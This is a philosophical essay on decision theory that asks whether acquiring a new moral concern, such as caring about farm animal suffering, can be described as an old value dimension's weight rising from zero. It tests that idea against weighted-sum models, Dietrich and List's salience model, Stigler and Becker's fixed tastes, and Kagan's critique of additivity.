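# Whether any new moral concern can be modelled as an old dimension of value with zero weight

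## Weighted sums of value and the puzzle about new concerns

Decision theorists often model what a person values as a weighted sum. The modeller lists the respects in which options can differ, scores each option in each respect, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that respect matters, and adds up the products. The person prefers the option with the highest total. Analysts have used such sums to compare military systems and sites for nuclear waste. In ethics, the same sums are a simple model of someone who cares about more than one thing.

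Some changes in a person's values look like the arrival of a new concern. For example, someone who has never thought about farm animals might start to care how they live. A weighted sum can represent this change in two ways. Either the sum has gained a term, or the term was always there with a weight of zero, which has since increased. The second description, the zero-weight rewriting, is arithmetically possible for any new concern, but it is much less clear whether it is ever the better description of the person.

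### Features, value functions and weights

Written out in full, the sum is

U(x) = w1·v1(x1) + w2·v2(x2) + ... + wk·vk(xk)

Here x is an option, and x1 to xk are its levels on k features. A feature, or dimension, is a respect in which options can differ, such as price, output or suffering (decision analysts say "attribute" or "criterion"). The value function v1 converts the level on the first feature into a score, since twice the output need not be twice as good. The weight w1 sets how much this score contributes to the total, relative to the other scores. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the usual normalised version, in which each value function runs from 0 at the feature's worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights are fractions that add up to 1. The sum can have many terms. They mention a 1998 study for the US Air Force in which Parnell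 and colleagues used 134 attributes to evaluate 43 concepts for new systems.

The theory dates from around 1960. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, trace it to economics and psychology, where researchers wanted to derive measurements from comparisons between things that vary in several dimensions. In economics, Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959, printed 1960) worked out which rankings of options can be represented by a sum of this kind. Roughly, with three or more features, such a sum exists when the person's ranking on some features does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) then explained in detail how an analyst can work out a decision maker's value functions and weights by asking her questions.

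### Two farms

Someone has to choose between two farms, which differ in how much they produce and in how much their animals suffer.

| | Output | Suffering | Total if only output counts | Total for output minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Farm B | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

If she values output alone, she prefers farm A, by 10 to 7. If she values output minus suffering, she prefers farm B, by 5 to 2. Suppose she used to value output alone and now values output minus suffering. We could say that she has acquired a new concern, and that her old sum was just output but has since gained a second term. We could also say that her old sum was 1 × output − 0 × suffering, and that only the weight on suffering has changed, from 0 to 1. Both descriptions give the right totals before and after.

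A weight means nothing until the scales of the features are fixed. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British manual on public decisions, illustrates this with thermometers. A Celsius degree is nine-fifths the size of a Fahrenheit degree, so equal numbers of degrees on the two scales are not equal changes in temperature. The manual also describes a car buyer who thinks price is very important. Price should get a low weight in her choice if the cars on her shortlist differ by only £200, but probably a higher one if they differ by £2,000.

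The same thing happens with the farms. If one analyst scores both features from 0 to 10, with 0 as the worst output and 10 as the worst suffering, the person who values output minus suffering has a weight of one half on each. If another analyst uses the two farms as the ends of the scales, output runs only from 7 to 10, a range of three units, while suffering runs from 8 down to 2, a range of six. The same person then has a weight of one third on output and two thirds on suffering, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

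A weight of zero stays zero when the units change, but it can still depend on the range of options the scale covers. If every farm on offer involved the same amount of suffering, the swing would be nil, and an analyst who sets weights by swings would give suffering a weight of zero however much the person cared about it. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example of an attribute dropping out in this way. A consultant is comparing offices on commuting time, cost and some other attributes. He judges that five more minutes of commuting to one office would be offset if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 per cent. Once the analyst has replaced that office with its hypothetical equivalent, all the remaining offices have a commute of 25 minutes, so commuting time can be dropped from the comparison, although the consultant minds commuting exactly as much as before. So "suffering had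 weight zero" is a claim about someone's values only if the scale for suffering covers more than the options she was choosing between.

### What hangs on the description

People want to know whether a moral change adds a concern or reweights old ones because they draw different conclusions in each case. For some purposes, though, the two descriptions differ only in notation.

Past choices give limited evidence about future values. Suppose the person chose farm A every year for ten years before she switched. If output has a weight of 1 and suffering has a weight of w, farm A scores 10 − 8w and farm B scores 7 − 2w, so A wins as long as w is below one half. Ten years of choosing A are therefore consistent with a weight of zero and with a weight of 0.4, although someone at 0.4 was already close to switching. Observers could have detected this real difference in values by offering a third farm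 with output 9 and suffering 5, which beats farm A by 7 to 6.8 at a weight of 0.4 but loses by 9 to 10 at zero. But no further farm could distinguish a weight of zero from a sum that has no term for suffering, because the two give every possible farm the same total.

The problem extends beyond zero weights. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup counts would also predict her choice correctly. Choices alone don't determine which features mattered to the chooser, so an observer who wants to predict what she will choose once all the cups are white needs other evidence.

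Ignoring something can be a judgement or an omission. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives an example that includes both, in which Fred Jones buys a toaster for his family. Fred starts with two criteria, even toasting and the risk of burns, and buys a Philips. His wife then tells him that a friend's toaster has a warming rack on top. Fred had not thought of warming racks, which is different from deciding they were worthless, and he takes the toaster back. When the family later assigns weights out of 100, the warming rack gets 15. Evenness of toasting also gets only 15, and this low weight is a judgement. Fred says that he cares about evenness most, but his daughter Caroline answers that every toaster on the shortlist toasts evenly enough for the difference not to matter much. At the end Caroline deliberately sets the weight on cost to zero to see the benefits by themselves.

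Someone who inspected only Fred's first purchase could record the warming rack as a criterion with weight zero, and the entry would look just like Caroline's zero for cost. Confusing the two cases matters little when the subject is toasters, but it matters more when the subject is animals. A person who considered animal suffering and decided that it should not count has taken a position, so others can ask for her reasons and dispute them. If she never thought of it, she has no position to defend, though she may have to explain why it never occurred to her.

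The question becomes more practical when organisations write down lists of values that they then have to use for a long time. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, point out that sustainability was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technologies and became a core one only in the wake of the energy transition. If a list already has a line for the new concern, revising it means changing a number. Otherwise, somebody has to add a line, choose a scale for it and go back to assess the options on that scale. For example, if the reformed farm-chooser has a ledger that records only ten years of farm output, she has no figures to multiply her new weight by.

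### Sorting changes of value

People who study value change tend to distinguish new values from changes in the importance of existing ones. In *Design for value change*, van de Poel (2018) proposed a taxonomy of value changes, arguing that work on designing technology around values had paid little attention to how values shift once a technology is in use. *Value Change and Technological Design* distinguishes a change in the relative importance of values from the emergence of a new value. A list of five types from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, separates both of these from a third case, in which a value becomes relevant to a technology that nobody had connected with it, as when the continued use of wind turbines brought new information about their effects on health. Health was already a familiar value, but it was new to turbine design, where one could naturally say that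 its weight had been zero.

Nora Ammann, who argues that human values are malleable, sorts changes in value differently, into three kinds. In value replacement, a person adopts a new value that displaces an earlier one on the same issue. Anna, for example, used to eat meat, but she changes her view of the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In value development, a person adopts a new value that displaces nothing, as when Bob goes on valuing courage and comes to value compassion as well. In value refinement, a person adopts a more nuanced version of a value they already hold. Clara used to understand honesty as not knowingly saying false things, and she now thinks it also rules out deceiving people by other means. Ammann does not insist that the three kinds exclude one another or cover every case.

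The zero-weight rewriting threatens to erase the differences between these changes. Bob's change becomes a rise from zero in the weight on compassion, while the weight on courage stays the same. Clara's becomes a rise from zero in the weight on deceiving without lying, while the weight on lying stays the same. Both changes follow the same pattern, so the weights no longer distinguish development from refinement. Anna's change also has a weight rising from zero, the one on the interests of animals, and differs only in that some other weight falls. Even this difference is less clear if the weights have to add up to 1, as in the normalised version of the sum, because Bob's weight on courage then has to fall to make room for compassion. An analyst can still recover some of the distinction from the ratios between the old weights, which stay the same in Bob's case but change in Anna's. But no list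 of weights can show that Clara's new concern grew out of her old one and Bob's did not.

Ammann considers an opponent whose view sounds much like the zero-weight rewriting: the values a child will hold as an adult are already present in latent form, and growing up merely unfolds them. She replies that this would have to mean the child could not have turned out otherwise, which is hard to believe, since a child who hates violence might become a pacifist or a defender of the state's monopoly on force. Her reply works against latent values but not against the zero-weight rewriting, which doesn't imply that the child had to turn out a certain way. The pacifist's weights and the other person's weights can both start at zero, and either can rise. The rewriting is therefore easier to defend than the theory of latent values, but it is also less informative, because we can't tell from a zero weight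 whether it will ever change.

### Three candidate feature sets

Whether the farm-chooser added a concern or changed a weight depends on the feature set, meaning the features her sum included to begin with. A change of values is a reweighting relative to a feature set if the new ranking can be computed from the features already in it. It is an addition if the person now distinguishes between options that agree on every feature in the set, as the farm-chooser does when two farms have the same output and she picks the one with less suffering. Her change can be either, because there is more than one candidate for the feature set.

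The narrowest candidate contains only the features the agent cares about. Schwarz likewise describes the properties in such a model as the ones that explain why the agent likes one option better than another. When she valued only output, suffering was not one of these features, so her change added a new feature.

A wider set contains every feature the agent can represent, whether or not it moves her. On this reading, we can't tell from the numbers in the table whether her change was a reweighting or an addition. It was a reweighting if she already knew what animal suffering was and had been indifferent to it, and an addition if she had no idea that one farm could differ from another in that respect.

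The widest set contains every feature, including those nobody has conceived of yet. It contained suffering before she looked at a farm, and it already contains whatever she will come to care about next, so every possible change in what she cares about is a reweighting.

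## How any change of values can be rewritten as a change of weight

A short calculation seems to turn every change of values into a reweighting, without any list of features. It requires only two functions that assign numbers to the same options, one for the person's values before the change and one for her values afterwards.

### Subtracting the old values from the new

Call the old function U0 and the new one U1. For each option x, let A(x) = U1(x) − U0(x), the amount by which x has gone up or down in her estimation. Now take the sum

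U0(x) + w·A(x)

If w is 0, the second term disappears and the sum is U0. If w is 1, the two U0s cancel and the sum is U1. The same formula therefore covers her values before and after the change, and we can describe the change as a rise in the weight on A(x) from 0 to 1.

For the farm-chooser, U0 is 10 for farm A and 7 for farm B, and U1 is 2 for farm A and 5 for farm B. Subtracting U0 from U1 gives −8 and −2, the negatives of the two farms' levels of suffering. The added feature is therefore −suffering, and its weight was zero while she cared only about output.

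The same algebra works when a person hasn't noticed anything new. Suppose a second person already values output minus suffering and comes to care twice as much about suffering. Her old totals are 2 and 5, and her new ones, for output minus twice the suffering, are −6 and 3. The differences are again −8 and −2. So the construction "adds" the same feature as before, with a weight that starts at zero, even though this person already knew and cared about the suffering.

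The same rewriting works in odder cases. If a third person stops caring about suffering, her values change from output minus suffering back to output, and the difference is +suffering. By the same reasoning, she has acquired a liking for suffering that happens to cancel her old dislike of it. Someone whose preferences are reversed, so that U1 = −U0, has added the feature −2·U0.

The construction therefore doesn't support either side. Someone who thinks moral change only ever reweights old concerns can point to w, and someone who thinks it always adds new ones can point to A(x), but the formula contains both whatever happened to the person. We can rearrange it as (1 − w)·U0(x) + w·U1(x), where raising w from 0 to 1 takes her from her old outlook, U0, to her new one, U1. We can write such a formula for any two outlooks on the same options, so it gives us no evidence about how she got from one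 to the other.

### One change, several added features

The added feature isn't unique. Units of utility are arbitrary, so if we double all the numbers that represent someone's values, she still makes the same choices. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, use an additive model of this kind and note that its value functions are unique only up to a common scale and added constants. The difference construction subtracts one function from another, so its result depends on the units we choose. The table shows the farm-chooser's change with her new values on three different scales.

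| New values written as | Added feature | Farm A | Farm B | Weight at which the farms tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ × (output − suffering) | −½·output − ½·suffering | −9 | −4.5 | 2/3 |
| output − suffering | −suffering | −8 | −2 | 1/2 |
| 2 × (output − suffering) | output − 2·suffering | −6 | 3 | 1/3 |

Every row starts from the same old ranking and ends at the same new one. In the first row she has acquired a dislike of both suffering and output, and in the last a dislike of suffering and an extra liking for output. The scale also affects how far into the change she would have switched farms.

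The obvious fix is to choose the scale on which output keeps its old weight, which gives the middle row. This is sensible, but it requires us to have already separated output from suffering, and to have assumed that output matters to her exactly as much as it did before. If her old values had also included the beauty of the farm, we could at least have checked whether beauty and output still counted in the same proportion. A single scale would remove both from the difference and leave only suffering if and only if they did. Either way, we are using a list of features to interpret the subtraction, which was supposed to work without one.

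### Extending the old values to finer options

Subtraction also requires U0 and U1 to apply to the same options, and often they don't. Suppose that when the farm-chooser cared only about output, she thought of a farm only as an output figure. U0 then has a value for "a farm with output 10" but none for "a farm with output 10 and suffering 8", while U1 has values only for the longer descriptions. Before we can subtract, we have to extend U0 to the more detailed options, and the natural way is to give every farm with output 10 the same value of 10, however much its animals suffer.

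To treat all those farms as equal is to say that suffering had a weight of zero. So the construction doesn't discover the zero weight in her old values, because we put it there when we extended them. (One could do the same with beliefs, by assigning probability zero to every event that a person had never considered.)

We could have extended U0 differently. Perhaps she would have chosen farm B at once if anyone had shown her the animals during those ten years. In that case we might value the finer options at output minus suffering from the start, and the difference between old and new values would be zero everywhere. On this reading, she learned a fact about farms and her values never changed. Or we might leave U0 undefined on the finer options and say that she had no view about them. Her choices in the ledger years fit all three extensions, because she knew the farms only by their output.

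*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2012) presents a model that separates the options as the modeller describes them from the options as the agent perceives them. Someone who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them. Once she can tell them apart, she may prefer one, and in the model this can happen without any change in how she ranks the drinks as she perceives them. If we extend her old values by treating the two drinks as equal, we describe her earlier behaviour correctly, since she would have taken either, but we would be wrong to add that she had compared them and found neither better.

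### Complete world histories

A defender of the zero-weight rewriting could try to avoid the extension by starting with options so detailed that nothing remains to be added. Standard rational choice theory, as Dietrich and List describe it, already gives a rational agent fixed preferences over fundamental outcomes, such as fully described states of the world. If U0 ranks complete histories of the world, those histories include every hour of every hen's life, so suffering was already in U0's domain.

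Standard theory can't itself show that an agent's options are described this fully. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, an essay on an argument by the philosopher John Broome, holds that the theory assumes from the outset that the representation of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent. Even if we grant the defender complete histories, his claim still requires that suffering was already a dimension of her values, with a weight of zero. But a utility function over histories has no built-in dimensions. It assigns one number to each history, so someone has to divide the histories into dimensions afterwards, and there is more than one way to do that.

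For example, we could describe each farm by its output and its net benefit, meaning output minus suffering. Farm A becomes (10, 2) and farm B becomes (7, 5). This loses no information, since suffering is output minus net benefit. On these axes, the farm-chooser's old values put a weight of 1 on output and 0 on net benefit, and her new values swap those weights. She has therefore replaced one concern with another, whereas on the original axes she kept her concern for output and added a concern about suffering. Both descriptions use the same two utility functions over the same farms, so we can't tell from the functions which description is right.

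We still have to choose axes if we define zero weight by indifference, though the defender might reply that we don't. On his definition, suffering had no weight if she was indifferent between histories that differed only in suffering, but which histories those are depends on what else we hold fixed. She was indifferent if we hold output fixed, but not if we hold net benefit fixed. A farm with output 12 and suffering 10 has the same net benefit as farm A and more suffering, and her old self would have preferred it because it produces more.

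More detail in the histories makes this problem worse. Dietrich and List discuss one definition of a property as the set of alternatives that have it. On that definition, ten histories have 1,024 properties, nearly all of them arbitrary groupings that nobody would think of caring about. Their own model specifies separately which properties motivate the agent, and they leave it to psychology to determine which ones these are in a given case. Moral philosophers have a related dispute over "consequentializing", which means including whatever a moral theory treats as morally relevant in its description of the outcomes.

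### Absolute priority and incomplete rankings

Some changes of value cannot be rewritten as a change of weight. Suppose the farm-chooser comes to give suffering absolute priority. She always prefers the farm with less suffering, however small the difference, and considers output only to break ties. If both quantities vary continuously, no finite weight on suffering produces this ranking. At a weight of 1,000, one extra unit of output still outweighs an extra 0.0005 units of suffering. At a weight of a million, it still outweighs any increase in suffering smaller than a millionth of a unit.

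No function that assigns real numbers to farms can represent her ranking. At each level of suffering, there could be one farm with output 1 and another with output 2. The second must get a higher number than the first, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of suffering can't overlap, because both farms at the lower level must outrank both farms at the higher one. Every gap contains a fraction, but a continuous scale of suffering has more levels than there are fractions, so the number line can't contain a separate gap for every level. Her new values therefore have no U1 from which to subtract U0. Dietrich and List exclude such rankings from their model by assuming that preferences are continuous.

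However, she acquired a concern and put it first. We can easily describe this change as an addition, but we can't describe it as a rise in a weight.

The obstacle disappears if the list of options is finite. A weight on suffering then gives the same ranking as absolute priority if it exceeds the largest difference in output divided by the smallest nonzero difference in suffering. For farms A and B this is three divided by six, so any weight above one half will do. The same method works for features that an option either has or lacks. Dietrich and List give an example with four cakes, in which the agent ranks every healthy cake above every unhealthy one and prefers sweet cakes within each group. Weights of 2 for health and 1 for sweetness give the cakes totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which match this ranking.

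Such weights depend on which options are available. When farms A and B are the only options, a weight of 1 on suffering gives the same ranking as absolute priority. Now add a third farm with output 9 and suffering 2.1. Someone who puts suffering first still prefers farm B, where suffering is 2, but at a weight of 1 the third farm wins by 6.9 to 5. Restoring the right order requires a weight above 20. An analyst who recorded her weights would see suffering become more than twenty times as important to her, although the only change was that another farm came up for sale.

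Incomplete rankings cause a milder problem. A utility function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one ranks higher or they tie. But a person can be unable to rank two farms without regarding them as equally good. We can model her with several functions and count her as preferring one farm to another only if every function scores it higher. Suppose two functions represent her new values, output − 0.4·suffering and output − suffering. The first gives farm A 6.8 and farm B 6.2, while the second gives farm A 2 and farm B 5, so the model leaves the two farms unranked.

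If her old values were just output, subtraction now gives two added features, −0.4·suffering and −suffering. We could still say the weight on suffering rose from zero to somewhere between 0.4 and 1. This is vague, but perhaps no vaguer than her values are. If her old values were also incomplete, each way of pairing an old function with a new one gives a different added feature, and we have no reason to prefer one pairing to another.

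### Fixed tastes under changed conditions

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed a more ambitious redescription of changes in what people want. Economists, they argued, should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. On their account, what people ultimately want are "commodities" that they produce from the goods they buy, their time and their skills. This approach changes what the options yield while keeping the weights fixed, unlike the zero-weight rewriting, which changes only a weight.

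Stigler and Becker begin with music. Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They answer that listening builds skill, so each later hour of listening produces more appreciation. Because the same appreciation now takes less listening, he consumes more of it, though his tastes haven't changed. Heroin has the opposite effect, since each dose increases the amount the user will need to produce the same euphoria later. If this reduces his demand for euphoria only a little, he will use more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

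The commodity also differs from the product in advertising and fashion. Advertisers persuade consumers, rightly or wrongly, that a product yields more of some commodity they already wanted. People who follow fashion want social distinction, and they have to keep buying new things to get it.

Stigler and Becker deny that they are only relabelling changes in taste, and they have a fair case, because their redescriptions lead to predictions that could turn out to be false. In their model, a tax on a harmfully addictive good reduces addicts' use of it relatively little, whereas a tax on a beneficially addictive good reduces use a good deal. They also expect people in rich countries to give more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both. They derive these predictions but don't test them, and they concede that their general thesis can't be proved directly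 and should be judged by how useful it is.

A Stigler-and-Becker account of the farm-chooser might be that she has always wanted to farm decently, and that a course in animal care taught her to recognise distress. We would then expect the course to have a similar effect on other people, and less effect on people who already had the training. If it had no effect on anyone else, that would be evidence against the account, although an economist could no doubt propose another hidden commodity to explain the result. No such evidence could count against the difference construction, because we calculate A(x) from her new values after we have found out what they are.

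An easier way to hold tastes fixed is to include the cause of the change in the description of the options. Suppose a visit to a farm changed her mind. Let F be a function of the farm and whether she has made the visit. F equals output if she hasn't and output minus suffering if she has. F never changes, and everyone could share it. But F is only U0 + w·A, with w relabelled as whether she has made the visit, and it implies comparisons she never made. F gives farm A before the visit a score of 10 and farm B after the visit a score of 5, as though she preferred the first combination to the second.

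Broome (1993) argues in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that welfare economists have made an error of this kind. By treating the causes of people's preferences as among the things they have preferences about, they came to believe that everyone must share the same "extended" preferences, and that these could be used to compare different people's wellbeing. The visit is a good explanation of why the farm-chooser's values changed, but it isn't one of the things she was ranking.

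Economists more often hold preferences fixed by treating every change as the result of new information. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares such a model with more permissive ones, including one in which fundamental desires can also change. Dietrich and List object that the informational approach inflates the agent's "ontology", the stock of possibilities over which she is supposed to have beliefs and preferences. In their later article, they explain that she must already have given some probability to every possibility that later turns out to matter, so she can't have been unaware of any of them. The model also has trouble with someone who switches back and forth, unless the stock of possibilities grows enormously, because learning only rules possibilities out.

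Dietrich and List cite Stigler and Becker as related work and don't aim the objection at them, but some of it still applies, since euphoria, distinction and stocks of listening skill all have to be added to the description of the household. The objection applies less to the zero-weight rewriting, because a weight can rise and fall any number of times and nobody needs to have assigned probabilities. In several worked examples, Dietrich and List give weight zero to the dimensions that play no part in an agent's preferences, and they add that she is typically unaware of the preferences she would have if other dimensions came to matter to her. Used like this, the zeros are the modeller's bookkeeping and add almost nothing to the ontology. The ontology becomes inflated only if we also claim that she was already indifferent, in her own mind, to everything she would later come to care about.

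## When adding a concern differs from changing a weight

The difference construction treats all changes of value alike because the modeller works out the added feature after the change. If the modeller has to fix the dimensions beforehand, adding a concern and changing a weight become different operations, and the modeller can be wrong about which one took place. Dietrich and List's 2011 model of salient dimensions shows how this works.

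### One ranking for each set of salient dimensions

In the model, options are points in a space with k dimensions. Every combination of levels counts as an option, even if nobody offers it. At any time, only some of the dimensions, the salient ones, help form the agent's preferences. The model gives the agent one ranking for each possible set S of salient dimensions, so with three dimensions she has eight rankings, one of which applies at any time. The notation x ≿S y means that she likes x at least as much as y when S is salient, and x ∼S y means that she is indifferent between them.

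Two axioms tie the rankings together. The first is that only salient dimensions motivate, so she is indifferent between options that have the same levels on all of them. If xS is the list of x's levels on the dimensions in S, then:

Axiom 1: if xS = yS, then x ∼S y.

The second axiom limits what can happen when S grows. In its simple version, a newly salient dimension can change her preference between two options only if they differ on that dimension. Let S′ be S with dimension j added:

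Axiom 2 (simple): if exactly one of x ≿S y and x ≿S′ y holds, then xj ≠ yj.

Dietrich and List's official version demands less. It applies only when her preference between x and y changes however we enlarge S:

Axiom 2 (official): if exactly one of x ≿S y and x ≿S′ y holds for every S′ larger than S, then xj ≠ yj for some j outside S.

Their Theorem 1 needs some further assumptions. The levels on each dimension form a range without gaps, and each ranking is continuous, so a strict preference survives any small enough change in the options. At least three dimensions are "effective", which means that each of them, if it alone were salient, would make her strictly prefer some option to another. Given these assumptions, her rankings satisfy both axioms if and only if there are continuous value functions v1 to vk such that, for every S,

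x ≿S y if and only if uS(x) ≥ uS(y),

where uS(x) is the sum of vj(xj) over the dimensions j in S. The value functions are the same for every S, and only the list of terms in the sum changes. Without the axioms, we might need eight functions of three variables to describe someone's eight rankings. With them, three functions of one variable are enough.

The sum comes from Debreu's theorem, which requires preferential independence, and the proof derives that condition from the axioms. Suppose x and y differ only on the salient dimensions, S. By the official axiom 2, we can enlarge S in some way that leaves her preference between them unchanged, and we can repeat this until every dimension is salient. Now take any x and y. By axiom 1, we can reset both to the same levels on the non-salient dimensions without changing her preference under S. Her ranking under S is therefore the same as her full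 ranking of options whose non-salient levels are fixed, wherever we fix them, which is preferential independence.

Dietrich and List's example is a consumer choosing between an SUV and a small car. Many people who used to prefer big cars switched to small ones once climate change became a political issue. They had always known that SUVs use a lot of fuel, and SUVs were still just as convenient. Suppose the SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, the small car scores 5 and 7, and both score 6 for safety, a third dimension. If each value function returns the score itself, the totals are as follows.

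| Salient dimensions | SUV | Small car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Convenience | 8 | 5 |
| Convenience and safety | 14 | 11 |
| Convenience and efficiency | 10 | 12 |
| All three | 16 | 18 |

The SUV's extra convenience is worth 3 whenever convenience is salient, and the small car's extra efficiency is worth 5 whenever efficiency is salient. Safety adds 6 to both totals, so it never changes the ranking.

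### What a change of salience cannot do

We can read the model as a strict version of the zero-weight description, in which a dimension has zero weight until it becomes salient and a fixed weight afterwards. Unlike the difference construction, this version could be wrong about the consumer.

Suppose only convenience and safety are salient to a buyer comparing two cars. The roomy car scores 8 for convenience and 5 for safety, the sturdy car scores 6 for each, and both score 4 for efficiency. Adding the salient scores, she prefers the roomy car by 13 to 12. If efficiency then becomes salient, both totals rise by 4 and she should still prefer the roomy car. If she now prefers the sturdy one, a new concern for efficiency can't be the whole explanation, because the cars are equally efficient. Perhaps safety has also come to matter three times as much to her, in which case the sturdy car wins by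 28 to 27. More generally, making a new dimension salient can't change how much the old dimensions matter relative to one another.

How serious this test is depends on how we read the axioms. On one reading that Dietrich and List offer, salience is a psychological fact about how the agent conceives of or perceives the options, and the axioms are empirical claims about how salience affects her preferences. On the other reading, the axioms constrain the modeller. If the consumer's choices violate them, the modeller has specified the dimensions wrongly or picked the wrong ones as salient, and can try again.

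The second reading can't be tested unless the modeller commits to an assumption in advance, because otherwise he can revise his model whenever it fails. Dietrich and List show in their later article that a weak assumption is enough. Suppose he assumes only that at most three properties are salient to an agent at a time, and that each option either has or lacks each property. Three such properties can combine in eight ways, so the agent can sort the options into at most eight levels of preference, and a ninth level would show that the assumption is wrong.

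The model also cannot represent a change from one positive weight to another. The person in the previous section valued output minus suffering, then came to care twice as much about suffering. With two dimensions, the model allows only four ways to score a farm: zero for every farm, output, −suffering, or output − suffering. None of these ranks farms by output − 2 × suffering, so no change in S turns her old values into her new ones.

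The difference construction does not avoid this problem. It gives −suffering as her added feature, so a modeller could enter suffering a second time, as a third dimension, and make it salient. The total would then be output − suffering − suffering, as required. But the model requires an option for every combination of levels, including a farm with suffering 8 on the original dimension and 2 on the copy, and no such farm can exist. The same problem arises for any other function of the old dimensions, since the old levels already determine its level.

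The original farm-chooser, who cared only about output, is different. Her added feature was also −suffering, but a farm with output 10 can have any amount of suffering, so suffering can be a dimension alongside output and become salient. The model therefore distinguishes two people whom the difference construction described in the same way.

Part of this result depends on salience being all or nothing. Dietrich and List mention degrees of salience as a possible extension. If a dimension could be partly salient, a change in salience could also represent a change from one positive weight to another. Acquiring a concern would then just be the case in which the weight started at zero.

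### A test that does without weights

The ban on copies leads back to the distinction between reweighting and addition. A change in someone's values is a reweighting if we can compute her new values from the existing features, and an addition if she now distinguishes between options that agree on all of those features. Exactly one of these conditions always holds, so we can use them to test which kind of change has occurred.

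If her new values are computable from the feature set, two options that agree on every feature in it must have equal value, because the computation has the same inputs for both. Conversely, if options that agree on every feature always have equal value, we can make a table with one value for each combination of levels, and looking up a value in it is a computation. So to tell whether she has added a concern, we only have to compare options that agree on every feature in the set. This test is axiom 1 with the feature set in place of S.

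The test works where subtracting utilities failed. When the farm-chooser gives suffering absolute priority, no utility function represents her new ranking, but she still prefers the farm with less suffering when two farms have the same output, so she has made an addition relative to output alone. The test also gives the same result whether we describe farms by output and suffering or by output and net benefit, since we can compute either pair from the other.

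On the other hand, the test counts any new values that we can compute from the old features as a reweighting, even if the computation has nothing to do with weights. Losing a concern, unlike gaining one, therefore always counts as a reweighting. If a person stops caring about suffering, for example, we can compute her new values from output alone. In Dietrich and List's model, by contrast, S shrinks in the same way as it grows. A single pair of farms can prove an addition, but no finite number of ties can prove a reweighting, because the next pair might differ in some respect that she has begun to care about.

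Whether the farm-chooser has added a concern still depends on which of the three candidate feature sets we use. If the set contains every feature, nobody can ever add a concern, because two farms alike in every respect would give no ground for preferring one of them. If it contains only what she used to care about, she has added one. If it contains everything she was able to represent, she has added one only if she previously had no concept of animal suffering.

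Dietrich and List's model can't show whether she could represent suffering. In 2011 they deliberately left open why a dimension lacks salience, and mentioned the agent's conceptualisation, imagination and perception as possible reasons. Their later article adds attention, qualitative understanding, emotive response and plain awareness. In their examples the agent usually knows about the dimension and is unmoved by it, like a voter who has always known that parties differ over religion. But the model would assign the same S to someone who had no concept of the dimension.

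### Pleasure taken in cruelty

All the examples so far assume that a feature counts in the same direction wherever it occurs. Many people would deny this about pleasure. They think pleasure normally makes things better, but that if someone enjoys being cruel, his enjoyment makes things worse. The table gives possible values for four acts.

| | No pleasure | 5 units of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Not cruel | 0 | 5 |
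| Cruel | −6 | −11 |

Preferential independence fails here because the ranking of the two levels of pleasure depends on whether the act is cruel. Adding a value for pleasure to a value for cruelty cannot reproduce these rankings, whatever value functions we choose, because 5 units of pleasure would have to score higher than none in the top row and lower than none in the bottom row.

Axiom 2 fails too. Suppose someone cared only about pleasure and now has the values in the table. Of two equally cruel acts, she used to prefer the one with more pleasure, and now she prefers the one with less. Her preference has reversed even though the acts do not differ in cruelty, the dimension that became salient. The official version of the axiom also fails, however many other dimensions there are. Suppose every dimension except cruelty is salient at the start, so that S can be enlarged only by adding cruelty,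 and the two acts differ only in pleasure.

A view that philosophers associate with Kant has the same structure. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but the reverse is true for a vicious person. Brown (2020) takes this example from Graham Oddie in *The Significance of Value Additivity*.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that moral philosophers overlook this possibility when they use the popular method of comparing two cases that differ in a single factor to see whether the difference matters. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In one of his cases a man drowns his cousin, and in the other a man who came to do the same finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels expected us to judge the two men equally bad.

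Kagan replied that this argument works only if a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every such pair of cases. He traced this requirement to the assumption that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate effects of its individual factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, following him, calls this the Additive Assumption. One of his objections is that somebody could produce another pair of cases, also alike except that one is a killing and the other a letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If both arguments were valid, killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die.

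Kagan also asked why the factors should combine by addition rather than, for instance, multiplication. Multiplication often gives the same ranking as a suitable sum. Economists commonly use "Cobb-Douglas" preferences, which raise the level of each feature to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Dietrich and List point out that taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A feature with zero weight has no effect on the product, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1. But this conversion fails for cruelty, because logarithms require every level to be positive and cruelty acts on pleasure like multiplication by −1.

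To find out whether someone gives a feature any weight, we would use Kagan's kind of contrast, varying the feature while holding everything else fixed and seeing whether she cares. If her values form a sum, the result will be the same whatever the levels at which we fix the other features. If they don't, she could be indifferent to the feature in one setting and care about it a great deal in another, so the zero-weight rewriting's claim that she gave it no weight would be incomplete until we named the setting.

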